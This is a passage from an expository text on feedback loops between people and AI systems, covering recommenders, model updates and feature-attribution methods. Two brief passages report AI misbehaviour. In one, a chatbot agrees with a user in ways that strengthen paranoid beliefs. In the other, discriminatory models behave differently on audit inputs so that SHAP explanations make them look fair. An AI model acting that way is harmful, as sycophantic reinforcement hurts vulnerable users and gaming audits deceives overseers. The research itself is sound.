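The first click is equally likely to be on jazz or folk. If it is on jazz, the pool now holds two jazz items and one folk item, so the next click has a two-thirds chance of being on jazz. After two clicks, the chance of having three jazz items is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chances of having one or two are also 1/3 each.

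This pattern continues. The clicks "jazz, jazz, folk" have a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and "jazz, folk, jazz" has the same probability, 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. Only the number of clicks of each kind matters, not their order. For k jazz clicks out of n:

```
number of possible orders:    n! / ( k! (n − k)! )
probability of each order:    k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!
probability of k jazz clicks: 1 / (n + 1)
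```

The result doesn't depend on k, so after n clicks every number of jazz items from 1 to n + 1 is equally likely. In the long run, the jazz share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. It has a 20% chance of ending up at 80% or more and a 20% chance of ending up at 20% or less, so there is a 40% chance that one genre makes up at least 80% of the feed.

The first few clicks have the most influence. There is a one in four chance that a user's first three clicks will all be on jazz. The pool then holds four jazz items and one folk item, and on average the jazz share will stay at 80%. Once the pool holds 100 items, another click moves the share by less than one percentage point. The feed then looks settled, as it would if the system had finished learning what the user likes.

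A user whose feed is 85% jazz will probably conclude that the system has discovered that they prefer jazz. Their history seems to confirm this, because about 85% of their clicks were on jazz, but about 85% of the items offered were jazz too. If the user did slightly prefer jazz, it would slowly take over almost the whole feed, which would greatly exaggerate the preference. Real feeds use many more signals, and some add variety on purpose, so the example's figures don't carry over to them. But the example does show that a feed dominated by one genre is weak evidence that the user strongly prefers it.

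Mathematicians call this kind of process an urn model, and *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) uses urns to analyse software that decides where to send police. Officers record crime in the places they patrol, and the software sends them back to places with recorded crime. The paper shows that this loop can skew where the methods it examines send police, and proposes corrections that departments could add without rebuilding the software. A patrolling officer is in much the same position as the jazz listener. Each patrol that finds a crime seems to confirm that the software chose the right neighbourhood, regardless of what patrols might have found elsewhere.

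### Users who steer the recommender

Unlike the imaginary listener, many real users choose their clicks based partly on how they expect the recommender to respond. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player to measure how much difference this makes. They recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657, each of whom listened to songs in two five-minute sessions.

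At the start, the researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, based on how they responded to the songs. They told the other half only that the study was about the general population's taste in music. Before the second session, some participants in each half read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, others read that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and the rest got no new information. The player chose every song at random, so the groups differed only in what they believed.

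Participants who had read about likes and dislikes used those buttons on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who had read about listening time. People who expected recommendations also gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than people who didn't, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, but this can't explain everything, because people who read about listening time used the buttons less than people who had no new information, even though their instructions never mentioned likes.

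In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described steering recommenders in everyday life. That figure is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the written answers in ten separate sessions, and the results varied widely. One participant wrote about giving a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk. Others said they ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones.

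That thumbs-up would normally enter the training data as a sign that the listener enjoyed the song, though the listener gave it because of a folk theory about how recommenders work. Kempton's valve theorists didn't change how the thermostat worked by turning the dial, but a recommender trains on the behaviour its users' theories produce, whether the theories are true or false.

A false theory about how a feed works can also last because it keeps people from testing it. Someone who believes that one click on a cat video will fill the feed with cats may never click on one. The system then records no interest in cats and shows hardly any cat videos, and the user never finds out what a click would have done.

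Signals that engineers treat as natural reactions have the same problem. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), Li, Kuo and colleagues interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Many deliberately skipped or clicked on posts to make their feeds more varied or more relevant. A quick skip might mean a person dislikes dance videos, or likes them but has seen enough for one day.

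Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, modeled the consequences mathematically for a user and a platform. Steering can help the platform at first if the user and platform want similar things, because it gives the platform cues it would otherwise miss. But data collected under one algorithm no longer show how people would behave under another. In the music experiment, only the instructions changed, but an analyst who saw ratings fall from 11.7 songs to 6.4 would probably suspect a change in the songs or the listeners.

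A platform could respond by tracking something users haven't thought of, such as how fast they scroll, but this will work only until they find out. The researchers suggest removing users' reasons for steering instead, for example by offering several algorithms to choose from. Their model assumes that users know exactly how the algorithm works. The researchers expect mistaken beliefs about it to make the problem worse, which seems likely given how little most users can find out.

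### How outputs change people's judgement

Users who steer a recommender change their behaviour on purpose, but their tastes stay the same. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants on changes that people don't intend.

In the main experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" slightly more than half the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these answers. A new group of 50 people did the task alone, then did it again with the network. In the second round, they gave their own answer on each trial, then saw the network's answer and could change theirs.

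| Who answered | "More sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| Network trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New group, working alone | 49.9% |
| New group, working with the network | 56.3% |
| New group, last of six blocks with the network | 61.4% |

The figures for the new group include only the answers people gave before seeing the network's answer to the same faces, so copying can't explain the rise. People had learned the network's tendency and applied it to new cases.

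The network exaggerated the original bias because the human answers were unreliable, matching the true average only 63% of the time. When the researchers trained a network on random labels, 53% of them "sad", it classified every face as "sad". That is the best strategy when the faces give no clue to the label, because it is right 53% of the time and guessing at random is right only 50%. When the labels were accurate except for a 3% bias, the network's bias stayed at 3%. A small human bias is therefore likely to grow most on the hard, ambiguous cases where people most want help.

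Human partners had much less effect than the network. In a parallel version of the experiment, people took the network's place, studied the first group's answers, and then chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, about as often as the first group. Participants who then worked with these partners' answers went from choosing "more sad" 50.6% of the time to 51.5%, a change within the range of chance. They changed their minds in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% when the partner was the network.

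Both the stronger bias in the network's answers and people's readiness to defer to an AI seem to have contributed to the difference. When the researchers labeled the network's answers as a person's, the share of participants' answers that were "more sad" rose to 55.3% by the last block. It rose to 54.6% when they labeled human answers as an AI's.

Another experiment tested whether people notice the influence. The 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right, and worked with three simple algorithms in turn. One was always right, one was too high by about 25 points on average, and one was wrong at random. After working with the biased algorithm, people's own estimates were 2.7 points too high, up from 0.6 at the start. That is a small share of the algorithm's bias, though the figure reached 5.0 in a follow-up with only the biased algorithm. Participants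 said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but by Glickman and Sharot's measures, the two had influenced them equally.

The researchers also tested a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. They also asked 100 participants to pick the most likely financial manager from line-ups of six people of different races and sexes. Participants picked a white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise.

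Glickman and Sharot repeated several of these results with new participants, but they ran the loop only once. They didn't train another network on the new group's answers, so the idea that small errors grow over many rounds is an extrapolation. They also didn't test how long the effects last. The clearest results concern quick visual judgements, in which people have little information and may reasonably defer to a machine, whereas an experienced radiologist might be harder to influence.

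A chatbot and its user can form a feedback loop within one conversation, without any retraining, because each message becomes part of the input for the next reply. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chatbot's tendency to agree can strengthen a vulnerable person's false beliefs, which then shape the chatbot's later replies. The researchers simulated 300 conversations about a worrying event at work, with one copy of GPT-4o-mini as the user and another as the chatbot. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. No real people took part, and the researchers had instructed the two copies to adopt particular personalities, some of them paranoid. The simulation is evidence that a chatbot can become more paranoid as its user does, but it is much weaker evidence about how a real user would be affected.

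### Loops that correct errors

Feedback can also make people and systems more accurate. In the dot experiment, people who worked with the accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 points to 13.5.

Pagan and colleagues simulated a feedback loop that corrects errors in a recommender system's records. Two groups of users were equally interested in an item, but the records understated the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Users' clicks on recommendations updated the records, and after 50,000 steps the gap had almost disappeared. When the researchers instead let recommendations change users' interests, those interests drifted towards very high or very low levels.

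The two simulations differ in where their new data come from. In the first, each click gave new information about an interest that the system had not affected, so later clicks gradually corrected its mistakes. In the second, the clicks partly reflected earlier recommendations. This is also why user corrections usually improve a spam filter. A person who moves an email out of the spam folder has read it and knows whether it is spam, whatever the filter predicted.

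In some feedback loops, people's responses to a prediction make it less accurate. If a navigation app shows that a road is clear, drivers move onto it and it fills up. This spreads the traffic more evenly, but if too many drivers switch at once, the jam may move back and forth between two roads. A driver who follows the app into a jam will probably think the forecast was wrong, though it may have been right until people acted on it.

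### Separating discovery from effect

A feed that is 85% jazz could belong to a devoted jazz fan or to a listener with no preference. A default rate of 20% could come from risky borrowers or from high interest rates. In each case, both explanations predict the same outputs, so nobody can tell which is right by watching the outputs for longer.

Better records help in some cases. If the music platform has logged everything it showed, an analyst can divide the clicks on each genre by the number of times that genre appeared. For the listener with no preference, the rates will be about equal. This works only if the listener's tastes have stayed the same. If months of jazz have made the listener fonder of it, the click rate for jazz will be higher, and the analyst can't tell from the log whether the preference came before the feed or after it.

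*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) shows that recording every prediction alongside the person's features and the outcome is generally not enough to learn how predictions affect outcomes. A model gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features, so the records don't show what would have happened to those people under a different prediction.

The paper also finds exceptions, one of which applies when predictions come in steps. For example, if a bank has only a low and a high interest rate, applicants just above and just below the cut-off are almost alike but pay different rates, so a jump in defaults at the cut-off is probably due to the rate.

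Randomised exposure is more dependable. The bank could take applicants with a predicted risk of 20% and charge a random selection of them the standard rate. If 10% of this group default and 20% of those charged the higher rate do, the higher rate caused half of the second group's defaults. A music platform could fill a few places in each feed at random, as Cen's player did with every song. The bank would lose some interest, and the platform's listeners would skip some of the random songs. In a hospital, withholding sepsis alerts from random patients could lead to deaths, so it would be hard to justify without real doubt about whether the alerts help.

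Another option is to hold some data back from the loop. A platform can leave a small group of users without personalised recommendations, and a bank can keep its records from before it used the model. An ordinary test set doesn't serve this purpose because it is usually a random part of the current records, and in the bank's case it would have the same 20% default rate as the rest. Older records avoid this problem but go out of date, because the economy and people's tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the loop.

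Users can run a crude version of these tests by opening a second account. In the jazz and folk example, each new pool settles at a share unrelated to the last one, so a second feed that settled at 30% jazz would be good evidence that the first feed's mix did not reflect a taste the listener already had. But if the first feed had already changed the listener's taste, the second would probably lean towards jazz as well, and the listener would take the agreement as proof that they had preferred jazz all along.

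## What happens to users' mental models when a system is updated

A user's accurate mental model of a system can become inaccurate when the developer releases a new version. Developers often have good reasons to update a system. For example, one trained on old records may do worse on new ones after a hospital changes its record-keeping software or a neighbourhood's population changes. Retraining on recent data can fix this, as long as the system's own outputs haven't distorted those data. But retraining can also move the errors to cases where users have learned to trust the system.

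*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. The software is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors, so she may make the wrong decision for some of those patients.

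### A better adviser and lower earnings

The researchers tested this with Marvin, the AI adviser in the assembly-line game described earlier. Over 150 rounds, Marvin was right 80% of the time until an update at round 75 raised its accuracy to 85%. The error boundary stayed the same for one group of workers and shrank for another, for example from all blue squares to only small blue squares. For the third group it moved, so Marvin made errors on objects it used to get right.

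Workers whose adviser, Marvin, made new errors after an update earned less than workers whose adviser was not updated, even though the updated Marvin was more accurate. They lost money while learning the new boundary between cases where Marvin was right and cases where it was wrong. Updates that added no new errors raised earnings.

The game's payoffs show how large the loss can be. Suppose a worker knows the old boundary perfectly, accepts Marvin's advice on the 80% of objects outside it, and does the rest without Marvin. In the worst case, all of the new errors, 15% of objects, are among those the worker still accepts:

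```
before the update:              0.80 × $0.04                 = $0.032
after it, using the old model:  0.65 × $0.04 − 0.15 × $0.16  = $0.002
after learning the new errors:  0.85 × $0.04                 = $0.034
```

The update can add at most 0.2 cents a round, while an outdated mental model costs 3 cents a round. The worker would have to master the new boundary in about five rounds to break even over the remaining 75, and Marvin would probably make at most one error in that time. If the update had shrunk the set of errors instead, a worker who never noticed it would still earn 3.2 cents.

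Long experience can make relearning slower. Suppose Marvin has been right about 60 round objects in a row, but after an update is wrong about every round object. A worker who judges Marvin by its whole record would keep accepting its advice until its accuracy fell to 80%, the point at which accepting no longer pays. That would take 15 errors and cost $2.40. A worker who knew about the update could discard the old record and stop much sooner.

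People may revise their estimates less steadily than that. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people worked with an AI, learned whether it had been right, and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of trials, they repeated their previous estimate. Some may have changed their minds slightly but rounded to the same number, and a single result is often a poor reason to change an estimate. The size of the surprise also helped predict whether people changed their estimate, so they might respond to a sudden run of failures more often than the average suggests.

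### Compatible updates

Bansal and colleagues borrowed a remedy from software engineering, where a new version is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. A fully compatible update to a learned system stays right wherever the old version was right. Few updates achieve this, so the researchers defined a score:

```
                        cases that both versions get right
compatibility score  =  ------------------------------------
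                        cases that the old version gets right
```

An update with no new errors scores 1. The update in the worked example scores 65/80, or 0.81, even though it wiped out nearly all of the worker's earnings. The score treats every new error alike, but an error does much more harm where the user has stopped checking. The researchers also define a local form of compatibility that considers only the cases a particular user trusts. Developers with many users can rarely find out which cases each one trusts.

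Ordinary retraining often produces models with low compatibility scores. The researchers trained models to predict whether offenders would commit another crime, whether hospital patients would die, and whether borrowers would default. They trained the first versions on 200 examples and the new ones on 5,000. The new models were always better at ranking people by risk, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score was for a simple model of hospital deaths, whose new version was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one got right.

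The lowest score, 0.40, needs careful interpretation. If the old model was right about 80% of patients, a new one with that score could be right about 52% at most (0.4 × 80%, plus all of the remaining 20%). A model can get better at ranking patients and still put more of them on the wrong side of a cut-off, which may have happened here. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is also a much bigger change than most routine updates.

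To make retraining more compatible, Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors to the loss, L:

```
total loss = L + λ × D

D = L  if the old version got this case right
D = 0  if the old version got it wrong
```

In effect, each case that the old version got right counts 1 + λ times. Suppose a borrower repaid a loan, but the new model gives a repayment probability of 0.3. The ordinary loss is 1.20. With λ set to 2, the loss rises to 3.61 if the old model judged this borrower correctly and stays at 1.20 if it didn't. Training therefore gives more weight to avoiding new errors than to correcting old ones. The researchers also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, but this worked less well, partly because the new model copied the old one's mistakes.

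Raising λ at first made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but raising it further reduced accuracy more. A developer can therefore often avoid some disruption with almost no loss of accuracy, but has to give up part of the improvement to avoid most of the disruption.

Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, tried to improve the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by giving extra weight to the cases a particular user tends to see. They imagine a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update raises a system's overall accuracy from 70% to 90% but lowers it to 60% on faces. She may stop trusting the system altogether if she notices, and otherwise she will trust it where it has become worse. In simulated updates, personalising improved the trade-off by about 20% on average. In a test on school records, the improvement was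 more than 300% for one student, but the trade-off got slightly worse for three of the ten students listed. The method also gives each user a different version of the system, so two doctors could get different answers about the same mole.

### Update opacity

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) uses the term "update opacity" for the problem that arises when even an expert who inspects a system cannot say why its current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. Ordinary explanations don't help much, because they describe only the current version.

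Hatherley describes two ways a doctor might get conflicting diagnoses from a system that is retrained. In one, the doctor enters the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. In the other, the doctor works at two hospitals that have each retrained a copy of the system on their own patients, and the copies disagree on the same day. The answer given after an update isn't guaranteed to be better, though the doctor may be tempted to assume it is. That assumption can't help the doctor choose between the two hospitals' copies, because neither is a newer version of the other.

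Commercial language models can also differ between hosts. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that Microsoft's Azure service applies default content filters to OpenAI models, while OpenAI's own programming interface doesn't apply those filters. One company that hosts an open model discloses how much it has rounded the model's weights to save computing power, while another hosts the same model without disclosing this. Users who switch hosts may need to revise their mental model even though the model's name is the same.

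Doctors accept test results from machines they don't understand. A defender of updates could argue that they can also accept a diagnosis from a system with a better record than their own, so these concerns don't matter if the new version is reliable. Hatherley answers that it is often unclear whether the doctor or the system is more reliable, and the answer can differ between groups of patients. He adds that the combined results of doctor and system matter more than the system's accuracy alone.

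The game's payoffs suggest that the reply is right about some users. A worker who accepts everything earns nothing on average at 80% accuracy and 1 cent a round at 85%, wherever the errors are, so this worker gains from any improvement in accuracy. The careful worker with an outdated mental model earns only 0.2 cents a round, less than the worker who accepts everything. Proven reliability is enough for people who would defer to the system anyway, but it doesn't protect people who have learned when to overrule it. Hospitals usually keep doctors involved because they want that kind of judgement.

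Human experts also change their advice without explaining why. Hatherley accepts that this can cause trouble, as when repeated changes to guidance on protective equipment confused doctors early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But a colleague can usually answer questions about a change of mind, and a single software update can affect far more decisions.

### Explaining and announcing changes

One of Hatherley's remedies is to explain the difference between versions. In the small loan model this is easy. Suppose retraining changes the weight on income from 0.6 to 0.4 and the weight on debt from −0.9 to −1.1. For an applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 2:

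| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Debt | −1.8 | −2.2 | −0.4 |
| Score | 1.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| Chance of repayment | 77% | 45% | −32 points |

The bank can tell the applicant exactly why the estimate fell, including that the lower weight on income caused most of the drop. But the table doesn't show which version is right, which a loan officer also needs to know. For a large network, an explanation would only approximate the difference between versions. Hatherley worries that such explanations could persuade people to accept wrong outputs and would give busy doctors even more to read. He suggests that simple, interpretable models may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions. One of their advantages, as the loan table shows, is that the effect of an update can be explained exactly.

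He also considers dynamic reporting, in which developers tell users after each update how accuracy, known weaknesses and error boundaries have changed. He doubts that such general information would help with particular cases, or that developers could keep it up if they updated a system every other day. But the first doubt depends on what the report contains. A warning that the model now makes more errors on elderly patients would be enough for the doctor in the readmission example, if the developer had tested for this. She wouldn't need to know how the model's reasoning had changed. Even a notice saying only that something had changed would give her a reason to start checking again.

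Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documents of nine AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Eight kept public release notes, but these covered new models and prices much better than changes in the behaviour of existing models. None of the seven that also ran a chatbot disclosed which dated version of the model the chatbot was using at a given time. DeepSeek recorded its changes, and its notes show that the model name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten releases in 19 months. One researcher did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so individual scores may be debatable, but the lack of chatbot version information is hard to dispute. Abraham and Bucknall propose that companies log every change to components such as hidden instructions, safety filters and the software that chooses which model answers.

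Compatible updates leave less to explain or announce, so they are the most attractive remedy where possible. But they can reduce accuracy, and Hatherley points out that developers need to know the right answers to calculate the compatibility score. Doctors have no universally agreed test for sepsis, so the developer of a sepsis alert can't be sure which of its old outputs were right. Many requests to chatbots also have no single right answer.

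### When a chatbot changes

The best-documented case is OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users, then restored GPT-4o within days after protests. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 #keep4o posts from those days. Some users had worked hard to learn GPT-4o's quirks, find prompts that suited it and build routines around its outputs. About 13% of the posts described this practical dependence, and 27% described emotional attachment.

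Those posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so they are weak evidence of how common such losses were. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, used a broader collection of 668,000 Reddit posts about chatbots. After GPT-5's release, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points, and users complained of inconsistent behaviour and broken writing and coding routines. Opinion partly recovered with GPT-5.1. By contrast, when Anthropic released Claude 4 and made its coding tool widely available, the share of negative posts about its models fell by 10.5 points. But these figures measure satisfaction, and users can be pleased with a new model while misjudging where it fails.

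Users may also notice a change and be wrong about what it was. Many described GPT-4o's successors as cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint across several generations of GPT models and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. If this is right, these users noticed a real difference but had a mistaken folk theory of it, as one would expect under update opacity.

A system can change in the middle of a conversation. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026, by which time OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Of the posts clear enough to classify, roughly 8% were mainly about this kind of switching or other changes to settings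 and safety measures. These users could no longer rely on the displayed model name to know which model they were judging.

An app update can change many things at once. Munira and Manikonda (2026), in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, matched 210,840 reviews of the companion app Character AI to the version in use at the time. Average ratings moved by about 0.3 stars from one version to the next, and unhappy users often asked for the old app back. But they also complained about advertisements and login failures, so the shifts in ratings can't be attributed to changes in the chatbot's behaviour alone.

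People protested about GPT-4o because they could see it had gone. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) looked for less visible changes by asking five chatbot set-ups the same questions twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. The chatbots scored 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5 for long-term effect on the United States and rated 15 possible reforms. Most answers were fairly stable. For four of the five set-ups, scores given 25 days apart differed by about half a point on average, usually less than the difference between two chatbots on the same day.

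There were three exceptions, but users saw little or no sign of them. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later date than usual for the end of its training data, and its scores changed on exactly those days. Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five days in the week before its successor came out. Mistral's chatbot changed in the middle of the month and did not change back, which is largely why its scores 25 days apart differed by about a full point. Even on a single day, two runs of the same questions on it differed by an average of 0.55 points. Vasilyev could separate the changes from this ordinary variation because he had 60 runs of identical questions to compare, but someone who asked the chatbot about one policy in September and another in October would have had almost no chance of noticing.

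## What feature scores, counterfactuals and examples tell their readers

People who see only a system's outputs can miss an update and may take a long time to learn where the system fails. Explanation methods, which describe a model's behaviour for a person to read, are supposed to help them learn these things sooner. A bank might show its loan officers a score for each feature of an application, or tell a refused applicant what would have got the loan approved.

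### What an explanation is for

A broker wants to predict which applicants a bank's model will approve. A loan officer wants to be warned when a particular output is wrong. A refused applicant may want grounds to challenge the decision, or a way to get a different one next time. An engineer wants a lead on how to repair the model. An explanation can serve one of these purposes and fail at the rest. If the bank truthfully tells an applicant that she would have been approved with another $10,000 of income, she learns how to get a loan but not whether the model was wrong about her.

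*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging research on explanations by whether it leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made. This standard leaves out explanations that people may be owed as a matter of dignity, whether or not they can do anything with them. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) takes this purpose from the legal scholars Selbst and Barocas.

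Whether an explanation is true matters for any of the practical purposes. An explanation is faithful if it reports what drove the model's output, and plausible if it sounds right to its reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that researchers often confuse the two. A program trained on human-written explanations can learn to give convincing reasons for a model's decisions that are unrelated to how the model made them. A judge who reads such an explanation next to a prediction that someone will reoffend has no reason to doubt it.

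Readers can't tell from an explanation alone whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning, because they would need to know how the model works, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine software that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would trust the nicer-looking explanations, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. The software would help users spot errors, but it wouldn't help an engineer understand the model.

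### What people ask for

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviewed more than 250 works from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other, and found that their explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil. An applicant might ask why the bank refused her when it approved her brother, or why it refused her this year when it approved her last year. These questions about the same refusal have different answers. *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that contrastive questions are often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because the explainer only has to find the difference between two cases.

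Miller also found that people rarely expect a complete list of causes. Explainers select one or two, with some bias, and fit them to what they think the listener already believes. People also find causes more satisfying than probabilities. A short list of reasons therefore suits readers, but they can't tell from it what the explainer left out.

### A simple model fitted around one case

The main ways of scoring features are easiest to compare with a small example, again using invented numbers. Suppose a bank's model uses an applicant's income and time in their job, and gives one applicant a score of 0.9. The explanation software runs the model again with one or both features hidden, usually by substituting values from other applicants and averaging the results.

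| What the model has | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.2 |
| Income alone | 0.5 |
| Job length alone | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Income by itself adds 0.3 and job length by itself adds 0.1, but together they add 0.7. The extra 0.3 comes from an interaction between them. Perhaps a good income adds more when the job looks secure.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains a single output by fitting a simpler model to the original model's behaviour on similar inputs. It works in five steps:

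1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Make many copies of the input with random parts removed.
3. Run the original model on every copy.
4. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
5. Fit a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few parts, and show the reader its weights.

For the loan applicant there are only four versions to run. Suppose each removed feature makes a version count one-ninth as much. The best-fitting formula then starts at −0.04 and adds 0.57 for income and 0.37 for job length:

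| Version | Formula | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Income alone | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| Job length alone | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| Neither | −0.04 | 0.2 |

The formula predicts what happens fairly well when one feature is missing, but badly when both are. LIME's weights show roughly how the output would respond to small changes in this input. A reader can easily assume that the weights describe the model in general, and will then be wrong about how it treats applicants unlike this one.

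Even a rough explanation can help an engineer find a problem in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. An engineer who suspects such a problem can confirm it by deleting the word and running the model again, so the explanation doesn't have to be exact.

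LIME can only find causes that correspond to the parts of the input it removes. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole picture, so removing patches would not reveal that the model relies on it.

### Dividing the credit

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The software starts with every feature hidden, adds the features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the score. Since the order matters, it averages over all possible orders:

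```
                            income    job length
income added first:          +0.3       +0.4
job length added first:      +0.6       +0.1
average (Shapley value):      0.45       0.25
```

The two values and the starting score add up to the output: 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.9. A model with 30 features has more than a billion combinations to hide, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses a shortcut suited to the type of model.

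Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values have three properties at once: the values account for the whole output, a missing feature's value is zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. These properties make SHAP a fair way to divide the difference between a given output and the average output. In Miller's terms, the average output is the foil. Kumar and colleagues object that nobody may have expected that average, and that it may not be the output for any real person.

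A Shapley value can differ from the amount the output would lose without the feature, though it is natural to read it that way. A reader who subtracts 0.25 from 0.9 expects the applicant to score 0.65 without job length, but the model gives 0.5. If the bank approves scores of 0.6 or more, the reader expects an approval where the model's score would lead to a refusal. The error of 0.15 is half the interaction, which SHAP divided equally between the two features. The reader can't detect this error from the Shapley values alone, because a model without any interaction that gave 0.65 for income alone and 0.45 for job length alone would have the same values, and for that model the subtraction would be right.

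LIME gave the same applicant 0.57 and 0.37. Both methods' calculations are correct. LIME's figures are higher because it gave more weight to versions close to the original. If all four versions had counted equally, its figures would also have been 0.45 and 0.25. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of such methods that all of them make assumptions, and that users rarely see what these are. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same output was below 0.5. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they ran into conflicting explanations in their daily work.

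Shapley values also depend on which features are listed. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding a duplicate feature. Suppose the bank's records contain a second feature that always matches job length, and the software treats knowing either one as knowing the other. The value for income rises from 0.45 to 0.50, and the combined value for job length and its duplicate falls from 0.25 to 0.20 (0.10 each), even though the model's outputs haven't changed. If one copy were a protected characteristic and the other a perfect stand-in for it, two auditors who listed different features would report different amounts of discrimination.

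Software can avoid this by filling in each hidden feature independently of the others, but then it runs the model on impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job. The model wasn't trained on such cases, so its outputs for them are weak evidence of how it handles real applicants. Kumar and colleagues describe a 2020 study that exploited this weakness. The study's models discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial cases, so SHAP explanations made them look fair.

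A positive Shapley value is also easy to misread, because a feature can have one even when increasing it would lower the output. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, the output is 2 − (x − 1)², and the average x is 0. Someone with an x of 1 gets a Shapley value of +2 but already has the highest possible output, so any change to x would lower it.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, found a similar trap in a model of heart disease. In their plot of similar patients, the SHAP value for age rose with age. But when they raised one patient's age and kept the other features the same, the predicted risk fell. Raising the age had also changed the SHAP values of the patient's other features, which the plot didn't show. This can't happen in an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each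 feature, like the score in the small model of income and debt.

### Heat maps

For images, explanation software usually colours the pixels that matter most. The simplest kind of heat map shows each pixel's gradient, which is how much the output would change if that pixel alone became very slightly brighter.

A map that colours a tumour shows where the network is responding, but not what it is responding to there. It might be the tumour's outline, the brightness of the tissue or a mark that a scanner left, though a doctor who sees the map will probably believe that the network recognised the tumour. Orgad and colleagues make a similar point about radiologists, who need to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features more than they need a list of pixels.

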